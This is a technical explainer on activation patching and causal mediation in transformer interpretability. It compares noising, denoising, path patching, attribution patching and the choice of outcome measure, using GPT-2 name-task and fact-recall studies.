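| Pure indirect effect | 2.575 (denoising) | −0.294 (noising) |
| Mediated interaction | −2.281 | −2.281 |
| Total indirect effect | 0.294 (noising) | −2.575 (denoising) |

The interaction is now part of the denoising result. Both methods change the component while holding its bypass fixed, and differ only in whether the bypass stays at its corrupted or its clean value. L9H9's effect depends on what the other heads are doing, and each method measures it in only one of these two situations, so neither result is the effect of L9H9 alone.

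The choice of reference depends on the question, even in the name task, where the corrupted prompt is arguably a natural reference because it lacks the repeated name that defines the task. A researcher needs denoising to find out whether a head can restore the right answer when the other heads lack the relevant information, and noising to predict what happens when someone removes the head from a working model.

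This weakens the claim that interaction contaminates noising in particular, but it doesn't affect the paper's main result. The interaction is the same under either labelling, and for L9H9 it is almost as large as the larger of the two effects. A single patching result can therefore be a poor estimate of the component's effect in another context.

### Reporting the interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction as a finding instead of trying to eliminate it, and Ikram and VanderWeele recommend the same for clinical studies. This is good advice, and following it takes little extra compute because a researcher who has already noised every head needs only one more patched run per head for each prompt pair. The two effects should appear alongside the interaction, because an interaction of −2.281 means something different for a head whose effects are 2.575 and 0.294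 than for one whose effects are 1 and −1.281.

The interaction is harder to interpret than to measure. Induction heads and negative name movers both have positive interactions, even though induction heads help the model find the right name and negative name movers work against it. Among the backups, a negative interaction doesn't predict which heads will take over from the name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret the signs in GPT-2 small because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what the heads do, partly by removing whole groups of them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge that other models and tasks may not have this kind of modular structure.

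A large mediated interaction is a good reason to test a component together with others, but it is too optimistic to suggest that a small one lets researchers trust their conclusions without that test. L11H2 has the smallest mediated interaction in the circuit, 0.002, yet this backup head switches from hurting the right answer to helping it when the name movers are removed. Its interaction may be small because changing the whole prompt alters all the other heads at once, and their influences on L11H2 cancel out.

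## Can an effect be assigned to one path through the network?

Patching a component's output can affect everything downstream that uses it. When a researcher restores the induction head L5H5 in GPT-2 small, its new output enters the residual stream, where the S-inhibition heads, other heads, the MLPs and the final logit calculation can all use it. The measured indirect effect combines the effects along all these routes. But the description of the circuit for choosing between names includes narrower claims, for example that induction heads matter because the S-inhibition heads use their output. To test that claim, a researcher has to change what travels along that route and leave the other routes unchanged.

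### Path-specific effects

Pearl defined such effects in the same 2001 paper as the natural direct effect. The researcher divides the arrows of the causal graph into active and inactive ones. Active arrows carry the value their source takes as the change in treatment spreads through the graph, while inactive arrows carry the value their source had under the reference treatment. The *path-specific effect* is the resulting outcome minus the reference outcome. It equals the natural direct effect if the only active arrow runs straight from treatment to outcome, and the pure indirect effect if every arrow except that one is active. Meng and colleagues' test with frozen MLPs also measured a path-specific effect.

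Consider a small system in which the treatment A is either 0 or 1:

W = A

M = W

Y = W + 2M + 3WM

W affects Y directly and also through M, so there are two arrows out of W, and each can carry either value.

| W on the arrow to M | W on the arrow to Y | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 |

The effect through M is 2 and the effect around M is 1, but the total effect is 6. The remaining 3 is the mediated interaction, which cannot be assigned to either route alone.

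To isolate the 2, W has to be 1 for M and 0 for Y. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call such a variable a *recanting witness*, by analogy with a witness who changes their story. More exactly, a variable is a recanting witness if an active path leads to it from the treatment and both an active path and an inactive path lead from it to the outcome.

### Why the witness defeats experiments

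In the system above, W always equals A, so both of W's values can be worked out from the equations. In people, W usually depends on unmeasured characteristics too. Avin and colleagues prove that the path's effect then can't be determined from data by constructing two populations, each with three equally common types of person.

| Type | W(0) and W(1), first population | W(0) and W(1), second population |
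|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 3 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

In both populations, W is 1 for two thirds of untreated people and one third of treated people. Treatment changes W for everyone in the first population, but for only one type of person in the second. As with the three aspirin populations, no experiment can tell them apart.

With the earlier equations for M and Y, the total effect is −2 in both populations. The outcome with only the route through M active is W(0) + 2W(1) + 3W(0)W(1). Its average depends on how often W(0) and W(1) are both 1 for the same person, which is never in the first population and a third of the time in the second. The path-specific effect is therefore about −2.67 in the first population and −1.67 in the second. Without the product term, it would be the same in both, which is why linear models are an exception.

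Pearl had left open which path-specific effects researchers can estimate. He later showed with Avin and Shpitser that experiments can't in general identify such an effect if there is a recanting witness, but can if there is no recanting witness and there are no unmeasured common causes.

One example is AZT, a drug for AIDS patients that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival directly, but headaches don't. A researcher might want to know AZT's effect on survival if antibiotic use stayed as it would be without AZT. Experiments can't identify this effect, because pneumonia would need its with-AZT value where it affects survival directly and its without-AZT value where it affects antibiotic use. Experiments can identify the effect if painkiller use is held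 at its without-AZT level instead, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

### Computing the effect in a transformer

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that every mediator in a transformer has a recanting witness, because the residual stream bypasses every component. They therefore suspect that patching doesn't isolate a component's contribution.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues are right about the structure, but the impossibility result doesn't apply when researchers have both values of the witness for the same unit. In a network, researchers have both values and can send one to the head and the other around it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' own proof relies on this to show that denoising gives exactly a path-specific effect.

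The interaction between the routes remains even with better access to the network. In the example, the route through M contributes 2 when the other route carries its reference value and 5 when the other route is active. A path's effect, like a single head's, therefore depends on the state of the rest of the network.

### Path patching

In their study of the name task, Wang and colleagues introduced *path patching* to measure how one head, the sender, affects another component, the receiver.

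1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a second prompt, saving the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output replaced by its value from the second prompt. Freeze every other head at its original value, and record what the receiver would now compute.
3. Run the original prompt a final time, replace only the receiver's value with the recorded one, and measure the outcome.

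Freezing the heads blocks every route that passes through a third head. The MLPs aren't frozen, so the measured route can still pass through them. If the receiver is the final state of the residual stream, the result is the sender's direct effect on the logits. Wang and colleagues found the name movers by measuring this effect.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They illustrate it with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, each with a connection that skips it:

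G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

1. Copy every component whose output goes to more than one place, until each path has its own copy of the input. This network has four paths, so it becomes f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.
2. State which paths matter. For example, the hypothesis that f₁ makes no use of f₀'s output means that the path starting at x₃ doesn't matter.
3. Give the original prompt to the paths that matter and a second prompt to the rest, here only x₃.
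4. Compare the output with that of an ordinary run. If the hypothesis is right, it shouldn't change.

In the system with A, W, M and Y, the first step would make two copies of W, one for M and one for Y. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that the final output matches Pearl's definition when the paths assumed not to matter are treated as the active ones.

Each skip connection doubles the number of paths. The 24 attention and MLP layers of GPT-2 small create 2²⁴ paths, or about 17 million, even without separating heads or token positions. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the same second prompt for all the unimportant paths, partly so that their software can compute the shared parts only once.

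They tested the standard account of induction heads on a model with two attention layers and no MLPs. According to this account, a head in the first layer marks each token with the token before it. When a token appears a second time, an induction head in the second layer uses these marks to find what followed it the first time, and predicts that again. In the scores below, 0% means the hypothesis does no better than assuming the two induction heads don't matter, and 100% means it reproduces the model's loss on every example.

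| Paths treated as important | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Standard account | 28.2% |
| Also other first-layer heads that read the same tokens | 48.6% |
| Also matches with up to three recent tokens | 55.2% |
| Also a tendency to repeat certain tokens whatever came before them | 73.5% |

The standard account describes part of what the heads do, but it leaves out most of their effect on ordinary text. Without a quantitative test, researchers could easily have mistaken it for a complete explanation.

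A high score doesn't guarantee that the list of paths is complete. If the model's answer is the majority vote of several identical components, any set that contains a majority of them will score perfectly. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore say that their measure tests whether the chosen paths are sufficient, not whether they are all the paths the model uses.

### Searching for edges automatically

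Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues mostly chose their paths by hand. In the same year, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It tests single connections between two components, called *edges*, instead of whole paths.

ACDC starts with the full network and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it replaces the value the edge carries with the value from the corrupted prompt and measures how much the model's predictions change. If they change by less than a chosen threshold, it removes the edge permanently. The edges left at the end are the proposed circuit.

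ACDC removes edges permanently, so it tests the remaining ones in a partly corrupted network. This helps with redundancy because, after ACDC removes one of two interchangeable edges, the other becomes essential and ACDC keeps it. But which edge it keeps depends on the order of the tests, and a different threshold gives a different circuit.

The search is also slow. In GPT-2 small, each head has three inputs, two that determine where it attends and one that supplies the content it copies. Counting these inputs separately gives 32,491 edges, and testing them one at a time takes about that many runs for each prompt pair.

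### Attribution patching

*Attribution patching*, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all of these effects at once. It assumes that the outcome changes in a straight line as the component's output changes, so that

estimated effect of M = (M(1) − M(0)) · ∂Y/∂M

The first factor is the difference between the component's outputs on the two prompts. The second is the gradient, which measures how sensitive the outcome is to small changes in that output. For an edge from component u to component v, the formula uses the change in u's output and the gradient with respect to v's input:

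estimated effect of the edge = (u(1) − u(0)) · ∂Y/∂(input of v)

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods, explains that approximating the effects of patching every component takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The forward passes, one per prompt, give the change in every activation. The backward pass, the same procedure that computes gradients in training, gives the outcome's sensitivity to every activation at once. Exact patching needs a separate run for each component because each is a different intervention.

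In the system with A, W, M and Y, the gradient of Y with respect to M is 2 + 3W, which is 2 in the reference run and 5 in the treated run. These estimates are exactly the pure and total indirect effects, respectively, because Y is linear in M once W is fixed. The researcher still has to choose between the two effects by choosing the run in which to take the gradient.

The estimate fails when the outcome curves as M changes. If Y = M² and M goes from 0 to 1, the true effect is 1, but the estimate is 0 using the gradient at the start and 2 using the gradient at the end. Attention can cause the same problem. When a head puts 99% of its attention on one token, small changes to its attention scores have almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero. But the second prompt might change the scores enough to move its attention to a different token.

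*Integrated gradients* reduce this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts. For Y = M², averaging at M = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 gives the correct answer, 1. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions and uses five steps for each. The first moves one layer's activations towards their values on the other prompt and repeats this for every layer, which would take about 60 passes in GPT-2 small. The second moves the input embeddings, which changes the activations in every layer at once and takes about five passes.

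The version that takes less compute also measures a different quantity. In the system with A, W, M and Y, moving the input from 0 to 1 moves W and M together, so the gradient with respect to M rises from 2 to 5 and averages 3.5. The method assigns 2.5 to the direct route from W. These two values add up to the total effect of 6 only because the method splits the interaction of 3 equally between them. This is a reasonable convention, but 3.5 is neither the pure nor the total indirect effect.

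### How the methods score

MIB is a benchmark for comparing methods like these. Its circuit track covers the name task, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question in four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. For each method, Mueller and colleagues build circuits of increasing size, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. They replace everything outside the circuit with its value from a second prompt and measure

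faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

where each term is a logit difference. One of their two summary scores, the *circuit-model distance*, is the average gap between this ratio and 1 across circuit sizes, so 0 is best. They also trained a model with a known circuit, which lets them check whether a method ranks the true edges above the others. On that test, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

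| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | Names, GPT-2 (lower is better) | Names, Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| With integrated gradients, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
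| With integrated gradients, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Surprisingly, exact patching does much worse than its own approximation outside GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because they ran it on fewer examples, as it is so slow. They also point out that it measures each edge alone, while the benchmark tests many edges together, but the same is true of attribution patching, so this can't by itself explain the gap. Either way, the benchmark measures how well a method finds good sets of edges, so a high score doesn't show that the method estimated individual effects accurately.

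Whole components score badly partly because including a component counts as including all its outgoing edges. The comparison leaves out ACDC, but Syed, Rager and Conmy had already reported that attribution patching outperforms it.

The benefit of integrated gradients depends on the goal. Mueller and colleagues' other summary score, the *circuit performance ratio*, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports both scores on MIB's private test data for 11 combinations of model and task. The input version of integrated gradients beats plain edge attribution patching on the performance ratio in all 11. On circuit-model distance, it is better in four, equal in four and worse in three. A performance ratio above 1 means the circuits tend to favour the right answer more strongly than the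 full model does, because they leave out components that work against that answer. Circuit-model distance is therefore the more relevant score for explaining what the full model does.

The shared task was a competition built on MIB, and most of its entries refined attribution patching. One team averaged the scores of several methods and got the best performance ratios. Another team kept only edges whose effect had the same sign when the team resampled the training data. This method's distance was 0.08 or lower on eight of the nine combinations of task and model the team tried, but 0.45 on multiple choice in Llama-3.1, where plain edge attribution patching scored 0.09.

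Gradient methods and exact patching are both still used in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces the gradient in edge attribution patching with a score called RelP and reports that it works well on MIB with Llama 3.1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used exact patching because they wanted to study the effects themselves, not an approximation. Researchers can also combine the two, using gradients to shortlist edges and exact patching to measure the ones that matter.

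One entry to the shared task, Isolating Path Effects, scored complete paths from input to output. Arad and colleagues explain that when other patching methods intervene on an edge, they affect every path that uses it, whereas this method can remove or replace the effect of a single path. On the name task, its distance was 0.02 in GPT-2, equal to the best score, but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5, not far from the 0.72 for randomly chosen edges.

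## How much do the replacement activation and the outcome measure change the result?

An effect is natural in Pearl's sense only if the mediator takes the value it would have had for the same unit under the other treatment. In a patching experiment, that value is the activation on the other prompt in the pair. Researchers also use replacements such as an activation from an unrelated prompt, an average over many prompts, or zero. Experiments with different replacements measure different quantities, even when researchers call them by the same name.

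### Which replacements are natural

| New value of the mediator | Does it define a natural effect? |
|---|---|
| Its value on the matched prompt | Yes |
| Its value on a random prompt | Not for the original pair of prompts |
| Its mean over many prompts | No |
| Zero | No |
| Its current value plus noise | No |
| Its value on the same prompt, with noise added to or removed from the input | Yes, but the treatment is the noise |

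Taking the replacement activation from a random prompt with the right treatment gives, on average, an interventional effect. This is like giving patients aspirin at random, at the rate treated patients take it. The effect would be natural if the random prompt itself were considered the treatment, but the treatment would then include every difference between two unrelated sentences.

Averaging can also produce a large measured effect for a neuron whose natural variation makes no difference to the outcome. Suppose a neuron is −1 on half of all prompts and 1 on the other half, and the outcome is the neuron's value squared. The outcome is 1 on every prompt, and copying the neuron's value from any other prompt leaves it at 1. But the neuron's mean is 0, so replacing its value with the mean lowers the outcome to 0.

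Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its mean in the knockouts for the name task. No input produces these mean values, so the knockouts don't define a pure indirect effect or a mediated interaction.

Setting a mediator to its mean or to zero fixes it at a chosen level, m. Researchers can compute the controlled direct effect at m by doing this on both prompts, but they usually do it only on the clean prompt and compute Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, m). This difference helps them decide whether a constant could replace the component, but it isn't a share of the total effect. Zero is often the more drastic choice because it also removes any constant amount that the component adds on every prompt, which later layers may rely on.

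### Positivity in a network

Researchers can set a mediator in a network to any value and record the outcome, so positivity never fails for lack of data. But if the network never enters the resulting state on a real prompt, they may learn little from the outcome about how the network normally works.

Even a matched prompt doesn't guarantee a natural state, because the patch combines values from two runs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose the natural values of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge. Copying the second neuron's value from (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from its centre. They prove that patching enough pairs will produce an unnatural combination for nearly any shape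 except a box aligned with the neurons' axes.

### Noise compared with another name

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) gave the first systematic evidence that such choices affect the result. It compared the noise used in causal tracing with swapping the key word for a similar one, such as the name of another landmark.

The factual recall experiment used 145 pairs of prompts and restored five adjacent MLP layers of GPT-2 XL at the last subject token. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but this peak hardly stood out with token replacement. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, token replacement gave the sharper result.

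Restoring several layers together also sharpened the peak. Zhang and Nanda compared the joint effect with the sum of the same layers' separate effects, using noise and measuring probability as in the original study. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the joint effect's peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum's. The peak from restoring ten layers is therefore evidence about the layers working together, and it doesn't show how much each one contributes.

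They also tested GPT-2 small on the task of choosing between Mary and John. They corrupted the second "John" in the prompt, either by adding noise or by changing it to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They then restored one head at a time on 500 prompts and counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

| Corruption and outcome | Name movers | Duplicate token | S-inhibition | Negative name movers | Induction |
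|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement, logit difference | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Noise, logit difference | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Replacement, probability | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Noise, probability | 0 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

All of these heads belong to the published circuit, but every combination missed at least two of the three name movers. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted "Mary" and the first "John" instead, almost every method found all three. Finding the name movers therefore depended more on which words were corrupted than on the corruption method.

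Noise also made L0H10, a head that helps the model notice the repeated name, appear to harm performance when probability was the outcome. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model instead of just removing information. On clean prompts, the name movers give "Mary" an average of 0.58 of their attention. Token replacement keeps this pattern with the names exchanged, whereas noise leaves 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovers 104% of the logit difference under token replacement but only 49% under noise.

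They call this evidence tentative and recommend token replacement wherever a suitable word exists. The effect of removing noise is still exact, but the concern is that it measures recovery from a kind of damage the model never encountered in training.

### A direction that works through an unused route

Copying a whole component from a matched prompt at least puts that component in a natural state. Copying only one direction within it may not. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues, illustrates this with a tiny network. Apart from a change of sign, it takes a number x and computes three hidden values:

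h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x, and only h₃ contributes to it. h₁ contains the same information but is *disconnected*, meaning it has no effect on the output. h₂ is *dormant*, meaning it would affect the output if it changed, but it is zero on every input. Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch in values from x = 5.

| Patched | Hidden values | Output |
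|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Both h₁ and h₂ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Only the sum h₁ + h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the patch changes the sum of h₁ and h₂ from 1 to 5 but keeps their difference at 1, so h₁ becomes 3 and h₂ becomes 2. The information in h₁ has switched on h₂, which no input does. The output exactly matches what a researcher would expect from patching the right variable, even though h₃ hasn't changed.

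Makelov and colleagues looked for the same problem in the name task. They used *distributed alignment search*, which trains a direction by gradient descent so that patching it changes the output as a proposed algorithm predicts. They trained one direction in the hidden layer of MLP 8 and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both meant to represent which of the two names comes first. They then tested both on new names and an unseen sentence template.

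MLP 8 isn't part of the circuit, but it sits between the S-inhibition heads, which send the position signal, and the name movers, which use it. Its hidden layer is four times as wide as its output, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of the hidden space are disconnected from the output.

| Patched at the last token | Fall in logit difference | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| All of MLP 8's hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
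| Trained direction in MLP 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All of the residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

As in the tiny network, the MLP direction loses most of its effect when the part that doesn't affect the MLP's output is removed, while the residual-stream direction loses little. Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, which suggests that the MLP's position between the heads matters more than what it learned.

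In their other example from a real model, they chose 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL recalls and trained a direction in an MLP layer for each pair. Patching the direction could make the model give one landmark's location for the other. The effect disappeared when they removed the direction's disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP layer had almost no effect. They also proved that every such patch can be matched by a rank-one change to the MLP's weights that gives the same output at that token. This could explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing found little effect.

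They recommend looking for directions in the residual stream, which every earlier component must use to influence later layers. They also recommend checking how a patch works as well as whether it changes the answer.

### A dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They consider such results ordinary facts about how networks spread information across neurons. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both papers.

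Wu and colleagues argue that the test for an illusion also rejects correct explanations. In the tiny network, h₃ is the right variable to patch. They remove the disconnected part of its direction and patch along what remains, (0, 0.4, 0.2). The output rises only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the full change, so h₃ would count as an illusion.

This calculation uses the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is shorter than the length of 1 that the patching formula assumes. Rescaling the vector to length 1 makes the same patch give the full output of 5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the illusion larger, but in their example it removes the illusion. The misleading direction also passes the rescaled test, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network, because the network has only one output number, whereas an MLP in GPT-2 small has 768.

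More generally, they argue that natural activations vary in many directions that later layers ignore, so a direction that represents a real variable can have a disconnected part. The size of that part alone is weak evidence of a problem.

They also consider the 4.2% of reversed answers a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 does the task correctly 91.6% of the time. A fall in logit difference can look large without affecting behaviour. With only two possible answers, if the probability of the right one drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the model still gives the same answer.

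Makelov and colleagues reply in an appendix that four heads write the position signal and three others mainly read it, so one component would rarely reverse an answer by itself. Wu and colleagues' own results support this. When they trained a direction in each head of layer 8 separately, every head scored 0%, including the two identified in the published circuit as carrying the signal. A component with a low score may therefore still have an effect.

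Their criticism of the facts experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it may not work for any other facts. A direction also explains little if it only makes the model return the other prompt's answer.

Both groups agree that MLP 8 normally contributes little to the position signal, and they got similar results when they patched it. A researcher who looked only at the 46.7% fall in logit difference could still have added MLP 8 to the circuit by mistake.

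### When an unnatural state is harmless

Grant and colleagues measured how far patched activations are from natural ones for three common methods: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and using a version of distributed alignment search. In each case, the patched activations were further from the natural ones than samples of natural activations were from each other. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the methods or their conclusions invalid.

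A difference is harmless if nothing relevant to the claim depends on it. In the tiny network, patching h₃ gives (1, 0, 5), a state that no input produces. It differs from the natural state (5, 0, 5) only in h₁, which doesn't affect the output. The state (3, 2, 1) also gives the same output as (5, 0, 5), so it is harmless for a claim that is only about the output, but misleading for a claim about which hidden value carries the information. Grant and colleagues conclude that whether a difference is harmful depends on the claim, and they don't offer a general test for harm.

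They constructed a harmful case using a network with three hidden units that chooses class A if any of them is active. Some natural class A inputs activate unit 1, others activate unit 2, and none activates unit 3. Patching class B inputs by adding the average difference between classes A and B makes the network choose A, as intended, but for one of the two kinds of class B input, this works only by activating unit 3. In an extended version, the same patch makes the network choose a third class in certain contexts, so a researcher who tested only other contexts would miss the problem.

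One way to reduce the risk is to add a penalty when training the direction. The penalty grows as a patched activation moves away from the average of natural activations that have the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. On artificial data, using only the penalty reduced a measure of distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the directions worked better on classes outside the training set.

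This is promising, but the evidence for better generalisation comes only from simple artificial tasks. The target is also an average, which may be a state that no input produces. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that a patch avoids unused routes. They recommend reporting how far patched activations depart from natural ones in directions that matter to later layers, and testing each patch in several contexts.

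### Probability and logit difference

The choice of outcome can also determine which components a study finds. In their experiment on names, Zhang and Nanda used token replacement and found both negative name movers when they measured logit difference, but missed L11H10 when they measured probability. After the replacement, the model gave "Mary" a probability of only 0.03, so restoring a head that works against "Mary" could lower that probability by at most 0.03. The threshold for detecting a head was a fall of 0.027, and L11H10 caused a fall of 0.022. When Zhang and Nanda instead replaced the original names with three unrelated ones, the probability of "Mary" was already about 0.0005, so they found neither negative head using probability. They still found both using logit difference, which has no lower limit.

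The two outcome measures also led to different conclusions about where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect at the last subject token by the total effect at the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When noise was used with logit difference as the outcome, the middle tokens had the larger total. The special importance of the last subject token in causal tracing therefore depends partly on using probability as the outcome.

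Zhang and Nanda generally recommend logit difference. It detects negative components, and it is unaffected by a head that raises the scores of all names equally, since that head doesn't help the model choose between them. With probability as the measure, the same head would appear helpful if it moved "Mary" ahead of words that aren't names.

### How the scale changes the interaction

The drug that doubles an outcome and the aspirin that triples it interact on a difference scale but not on a log scale. The same happens in language models. Suppose a model must choose between two words, and the ratio of the right word's probability to the wrong word's is 1 in the corrupted run, 2 with noising, 3 with denoising and 6 in the clean run. Under softmax, the logit difference is the logarithm of this ratio, so we can express the same four runs in three ways.

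| Outcome | Corrupted | Noising | Denoising | Clean | Pure indirect | Total indirect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Logit difference | 0 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.79 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 |

The interaction is positive for the ratio, zero for the logit difference and negative for the probability. Depending on the measure, a researcher could therefore describe the same component in the same model as part of an AND gate, as independent of the rest of the network, or as part of an OR gate.

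This matters for the gender-bias study, because Vig and colleagues inferred synergy between neurons from effects on a ratio. The joint effect was 112.3, while the individual effects summed to 4.0. An effect of 112.3 means the ratio became about 113 times as large, and the natural logarithm of 113 is 4.7. For small effects, the change in the logarithm is close to the proportional change, so the individual effects would still sum to roughly 4 on the log scale. The comparison is rough because the published figures are averages over prompts, and the logarithm of an average isn't the average of the logarithms. But it suggests that most of the apparent synergy comes from measuring effects on the ratio instead of its logarithm.

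Their finding that direct and indirect effects add up on Winobias depends less on the scale, because the total effects there are small.

The right scale depends on the question. Logit difference is a natural choice for studying mechanisms because components add their outputs to the residual stream, and the final logits are a linear function of that stream apart from some rescaling. Probability may be more relevant to how often a model gives a harmful answer. Some interactions remain on any scale. If restoring a component raises the outcome on the corrupted prompt, but corrupting it also raises the outcome on the clean prompt, then its effect changes direction. For a single pair of prompts, no increasing function of the outcome can remove that change.

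### How much circuit scores vary

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on all these choices because the researcher has to replace everything outside the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) recalculates the score for the name circuit in several ways. Replacing individual connections outside the circuit gave substantially higher scores than replacing whole components. The score also rose steadily with the number of prompts used to calculate the mean activations.

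Some methods gave scores above 100% or below 0%. A score below 0% means the remaining circuit does worse than the baseline. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* argues that Wang and colleagues would have had less confidence in their circuit if they had seen such scores, and might have chosen different connections. With different connections, they might also have proposed a different algorithm. The 87% score for the 26 heads therefore depends on both the circuit and the replacement method.

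Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite this work and a 2026 paper by Méloux and colleagues as evidence that circuit evaluations vary considerably with the ablation method, prompt distribution and data sample. Using more prompts can reduce the variation between samples, but it won't make different replacement methods give the same result.

### What to report

A patching study should state the two conditions it contrasts and exactly what differs between them. It should also say which run is the reference for the rest of the network, where the replacement values come from, and which outcome scale it uses. Vaidyanathan and colleagues provide enough detail to describe one of their results in these terms. On 1,000 prompt pairs, giving the circuit's 26 heads their values from a prompt with three unrelated names lowered the clean prompt's logit difference by 4.75 ± 0.14.

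The ± 0.14 is a 95% confidence interval for the average effect over 1,000 prompt pairs. The standard deviation between pairs is about 2.3, so the effect on a single pair is much less predictable than the interval might suggest. Studies should report this standard deviation as well.

The interval is also valid only if future prompts come from the same templates and the replacement method stays the same. To find out whether a conclusion depends on the method, researchers have to repeat the experiment with another reasonable corruption or outcome measure. This takes little computing time if the conclusion is about a few heads.
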